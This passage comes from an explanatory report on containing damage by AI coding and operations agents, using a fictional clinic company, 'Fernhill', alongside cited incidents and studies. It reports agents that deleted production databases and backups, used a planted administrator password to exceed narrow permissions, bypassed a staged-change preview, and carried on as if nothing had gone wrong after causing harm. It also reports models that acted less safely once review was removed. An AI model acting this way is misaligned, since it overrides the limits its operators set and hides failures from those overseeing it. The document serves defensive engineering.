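Amazon doesn't say whether a colleague must review each command or only the request for access, or how long approved access lasts. If the colleague reviews only the request, an agent could still run a destructive command afterwards. Reviewing each command would make the rule work more like Fernhill's broker, but it would also create more prompts for people to approve by habit.

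It is also unclear who counts as a peer and whether the rule applies to an agent with its own account. The statement doesn't mention emergencies, when engineers may need access before a colleague is available. Amazon says it added numerous safeguards but names only peer review. It has given no figures on how many harmful changes the review has stopped or how much it slows engineers down.

### The cost of too little access

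Tighter limits can also make an agent less effective. *Bounded Agents* measured this effect on 949 combinations of ordinary tasks and attacks. Its controls lowered the task completion rate by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. The effect varied widely. In the banking tests, the completion rate fell from 68.8% to 50.0% with refusals and to 58.8% with approvals.

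A problem may be harder to notice when an agent finishes a task with too little information than when it can't finish at all.

At Fernhill, the appointment bug might affect only clinics that changed their time zone after signing up. The staging database has no such clinics because nobody thought to create one. An agent that could read only staging might blame the wrong piece of code and propose a fix that passed every test. The engineer would then have to approve or reject a change to the live system that was based on a mistaken diagnosis.

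Giving the agent more read access could prevent this without letting it change anything. But live logs may contain patients' names, and the agent would send whatever it read to the model provider. Fernhill could have the broker remove names and contact details from the logs before passing them on. The agent would still see the clinics' time zones and the appointment times, which are probably enough to find the bug.

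## Backups, undo and time to intervene

The harm from an action depends partly on whether anyone can reverse it and how soon somebody notices. Suppose the Fernhill engineer approves the agent's change to the 40 appointments, but the diagnosis is wrong. If Fernhill saved the old times first, it can restore them within minutes. But if the website has already emailed the new times to patients, some will arrive at the wrong hour even if Fernhill restores the database.

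### Which actions can be reversed

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes. The examples here are Fernhill's.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading a staging log |
| Restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Editing a code file that nobody has merged |
| Compensable | A further step, at a known and limited cost | Shutting down a test server rented by mistake |
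| Hard to recover | Help from a person or another organisation, or effort with no clear limit | Deleting the live database when a separate backup exists |
| Irreversible | Nothing works | Emailing patients, or publishing a password |

An agent can undo a change exactly only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent already has permission to write it back, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. The appointment change stopped meeting the last condition when the emails went out. A leaked password never meets it; Fernhill can replace the password to prevent further use, but it can't take back anything a stranger has already copied.

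The class also depends on the circumstances. Reversing a merged code change takes a minute, but if the faulty code has run on the live website and erased appointments, restoring the old code won't bring them back. Even the people who designed the classes found them hard to apply. Sufi reviewed 148 of the pair's draft ratings with AI assistance and agreed with only 75, usually preferring a stricter class.

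A restore can also destroy newer work. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and someone else edited it afterwards. Restoring the version from before the agent's edit erased the later edit in all eight tests. A tool that merged the versions kept the later edit in the four tests where the edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file unchanged in the four where they were on the same line. Fernhill has the same problem with its nightly backups. If an agent deletes the live database at four in the afternoon, restoring the midnight copy loses 16 hours of bookings.

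*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Where the outcome was known, recovery was easy in 31% of cases and took substantial effort in 29%. In the other 40%, at least some of the harm was permanent. Permanent harm is probably less common in everyday use, because people are less likely to report a file they quickly recovered.

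### Keeping backups out of the agent's reach

A deleted database can't be restored if its backups are lost too. Jarmak therefore recommends keeping the means of recovery where the same failure can't affect them. No credential available to the agent should be able to delete, rewrite or replace a backup, or shorten the time the company keeps it. A separate administrative account should control the backups, and the agent shouldn't be able to get access to that account through its usual process for requesting extra permissions.

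The retention period is easy to overlook. Suppose Fernhill keeps each nightly copy for 30 days and blocks the agent from deleting any of them. If the agent can still shorten the retention period to one day, the backup service will automatically delete 29 copies, and the log may show only a routine cleanup.

An agent can also get around its permissions indirectly, by using a stored administrator's password. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, planted one in a test database and gave small language models narrow permissions. The models used the password in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly to make a change that their own account couldn't. One model used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the password.

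Jarmak's test checks the boundary in both directions, because a refusal doesn't show that permitted work succeeds, and a success doesn't show what else the credential allows. At Fernhill, it might look like this:

| Credential | Action to try | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's everyday role | Read the time of the last backup and the result of the last restore test | Works |
| The agent's everyday role | Change the live database | Refused |
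| Temporary credential for an approved change | Make the approved change | Works |
| Temporary credential for an approved change | Delete the appointments table | Refused |
| Either | Delete a backup or shorten its retention period | Refused |
| Either | Take on the backup administrator's role or edit the rules on who may do so | Refused |

Fernhill passes only if every row gives the required result. It should repeat the test whenever there is a change to a role, a scope or a service the agent can call. Ideally, it should test on a disposable backup under the same rules, in case a forbidden action works.

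Jarmak's direct evidence for this practice is two practitioners' accounts. Kaya and colleagues support parts of it with an experiment. They ran a set of scripted mistakes on four common databases, and restoring the minimum backup each vendor recommends undid every loss of the rows they were tracking. On two of the databases, however, an administrator account created by one of the mistakes survived the restore, so a company recovering from a hijacking would have to look for such accounts separately.

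Agents often deleted backup copies kept beside the original. When the small models worked on databases with standard settings, 215 of the 392 trials with a permanent loss destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table. This was partly because one task told the agent to remove everything that wasn't on a list, and the copy wasn't on it. But an agent asked to free up disk space also deleted the copy in some trials, perhaps because a backup can look like unneeded data.

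### How long a person has to respond

The reported deletion of about 48,000 files in 103 seconds works out at roughly 466 files a second. The number lost depends on how long it takes someone to notice and stop the script:

files lost ≈ 466 × (seconds to notice + seconds to stop it)

| Time until someone stops the script | Files lost |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 2,330 (5%) |
| 30 seconds | 13,980 (29%) |
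| 60 seconds | 27,960 (58%) |
| 103 seconds or more | All of them |

An engineer who reads an alert after five minutes is more than three minutes too late to intervene. The PocketOS deletion left even less time, because it took a single request that nobody could interrupt once Railway had accepted it.

If the computer allowed only 100 deletions a minute, the same script would need eight hours, and an engineer who stopped it after five minutes would lose 500 files. This limit wouldn't help with a single request that deletes a whole database.

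Monitoring can therefore limit harm that builds up over time, such as a slow leak of records, a growing cloud bill, or a faulty job that corrupts a few appointments every night. It can also shorten the time a stolen password remains useful. Harm that happens in one step has to be prevented or delayed. Fernhill can delay a deletion or an outgoing email, but it has to prevent an agent from reading a secret.

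For a backup to be useful, someone also has to notice the damage in time. If Fernhill keeps backups for 30 days and finds the corrupted appointments 40 days after the corruption began, every remaining copy contains some of the damage. Zhong and colleagues studied public reports of harm caused by agents. In the cases where it was known when or whether users noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately, 10% found out later and 8% were still unaware. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

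A company also cannot rely on an agent to take more care when nobody will check its work. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to choose their next action in a set of scenarios. When they rewrote the scenarios to remove the review before an action took effect, 52.3% of previously safe responses became unsafe. Some of those responses may have been unsafe only because the review was gone, but the models had still failed to adjust to its absence.

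### Delayed deletion and staged changes at Railway

Railway extended its 48-hour deletion delay to requests sent by programs and, according to Abdelwahab, also began delaying the deletion of backups. Under the new rules, PocketOS could have undone the deletion without waiting for Railway's staff to find a copy.

A 48-hour delay doesn't always include a working day. If an agent deleted an old archive on Friday evening, the delay would run out on Sunday, before anyone returned to work. PocketOS also lost its database on a Friday, but a company would soon notice that a live database was missing.

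Delayed deletion doesn't protect data from being overwritten. *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, a post by denseflux on Railway's forum, describes asking an agent to set up a new program with its own database. The agent instead connected the program to the production database, which the program overwrote. The user was on a cheap plan without backups, and Railway's automated reply said the company doesn't restore data after "user-initiated actions". Customers evidently can't rely on the copies Railway keeps for disasters in such cases.

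Railway also has staged changes, a form of dry run that lists proposed changes but applies none until the user deploys them. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, another customer, danniel-porto, thought an agent had erased a database while investigating a crash. The screenshots showed that the deletion had only been proposed and was ultimately marked "Discarded". According to Railway's automated reply, the data was never touched.

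Staged changes already existed when the PocketOS deletion happened, but the agent bypassed them by sending its request directly to Railway. This kind of preview protects a database only if every deletion has to go through it.

Abdelwahab promised that Railway would review how customers choose a token's scope. He also recommended a newer way to connect agents, with short-lived tokens, a choice of projects and a fixed set of tools. He said that with this method "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue", which is an overstatement because an agent can misuse a permitted tool. His statement doesn't include figures for how often customers have used the delay to reverse a deletion.

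### Replit's restore points and database branches

Replit separated its development and production databases after the SaaStr deletion, and now describes different recovery methods for each. Rolling back to a checkpoint returns the code, the development database and the agent's memory to an earlier state, but does not change production.

Replit keeps a continuous history of the production database, and the user can restore it to any second in the last seven days. With such a history, Fernhill could go back to the moment before a deletion and lose almost no bookings. Paying customers can also schedule daily full backups.

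Replit's restore tool can cause data loss because it replaces the live data, and afterwards the user can go back further but not forward. If someone chose 09:00 when they meant 14:59, the tool couldn't recover the nearly six hours in between. Users can look at the old data before restoring it, but changing the database's credentials may make earlier history impossible to view. After a leak, a company would want to change those credentials quickly, but if it does so before checking the old data, it may no longer be able to check it.

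Users can also cut the history to six hours or turn it off. Under Jarmak's rule, an agent shouldn't be able to access that setting.

SaaStr credited Replit with addressing many of the problems, but still questioned whether people without a developer should use this approach to build commercial apps that hold customer data.

A database branch starts with the same contents as the original database and then changes independently, so an agent can test a change on realistic data. Neon, a database company, also offers snapshots, which record a branch's data and structure at one moment and can restore them instantly. A Fernhill agent could test its appointment fix on a branch, and an engineer could compare the results with the live data.

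Neon points out that databases don't merge the way code does. Fernhill would therefore have to run the tested command again on the live database, where clinics might have changed some appointments in the meantime. A branch of live data also contains real patients' names, so a leak from it would be as serious as one from the live database.

### Snapshots before each action

Some systems automatically save a copy of the data before a risky operation. Apache Cassandra, one of the databases that Kaya and colleagues tested, takes a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table. It permanently lost no tracked rows in 432 trials with standard settings, compared with a loss rate of 15% on MySQL and SQLite. The researchers restored the data seconds after each mistake, so they didn't test what happens when a mistake goes unnoticed for a week.

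OpenDev, the coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), takes a snapshot at every step that changes files and has a single command for undoing changes. It also keeps a quick undo list, but this holds only the last 50 operations and leaves out anything the agent did through the command line.

Deciding when to restore a backup is hard. The system in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) takes a snapshot before a command that changes something, restores it if the command reports an error, and discards it if the command succeeds. This works for a failed installation, but a command that deletes the wrong folder usually reports no error, so the system discards the snapshot needed to recover the folder.

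### How YoloFS undoes an agent's changes

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system for Linux that lets the agent inspect the effects of each command and reverse them:

1. The agent runs a command. It sees the computer's files as usual, but YoloFS stores any changes separately and leaves the originals alone.
2. YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
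3. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach.
4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either applies or discards them. The agent can't apply them itself.

The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, such as a code-checking program that also deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight of the 11.

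In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them because they seemed to be part of the job. One script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took for normal deployment behaviour. The user could still have rejected these changes, but only by spotting the problem in the final review.

Eleven tasks are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. The projects were also tiny, with 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easier to notice than it would be among thousands of changed files.

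YoloFS added little inconvenience. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with it and 98% without, and users had to step in 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. In a test on the Linux kernel's code, applying more than 100,000 changed files at the end added 3.5 seconds.

YoloFS's main limit is that it covers only files on the computer. It can't undo the reading of a secret, so it asks the user before the agent opens files in sensitive places. It also can't reverse a request to a cloud provider. *AgentRewind*, a system by Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), restores the agent's conversation along with its project files, but it can't undo network requests or calls to outside services either.

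### Undoing actions in outside services

To reverse something in another company's system, an agent usually has to send a second request, such as a cancellation for a booking. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) automates this by recording each call and looking up an action that compensates for it. If it finds none, it treats the call as having no side effects. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier instead treats an unknown action as irreversible. That is safer for Fernhill, because an action with no entry may still have sent an email.

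An agent may get no confirmation that its first request worked. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on tasks where the service carried out a request but the confirmation got lost. Simply retrying repeated the effect, for example by charging a customer twice, in 53% of trials. Giving each request a unique number lowered this only to 45%, because most services didn't check the number. There were no duplicates in the three tasks whose services did check it.

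Fernhill could hold the agent's emails for ten minutes before sending them. An engineer who spotted the wrong appointment times during that period could cancel the emails. After that, Fernhill could only send a correction and hope that patients read it before they left home.
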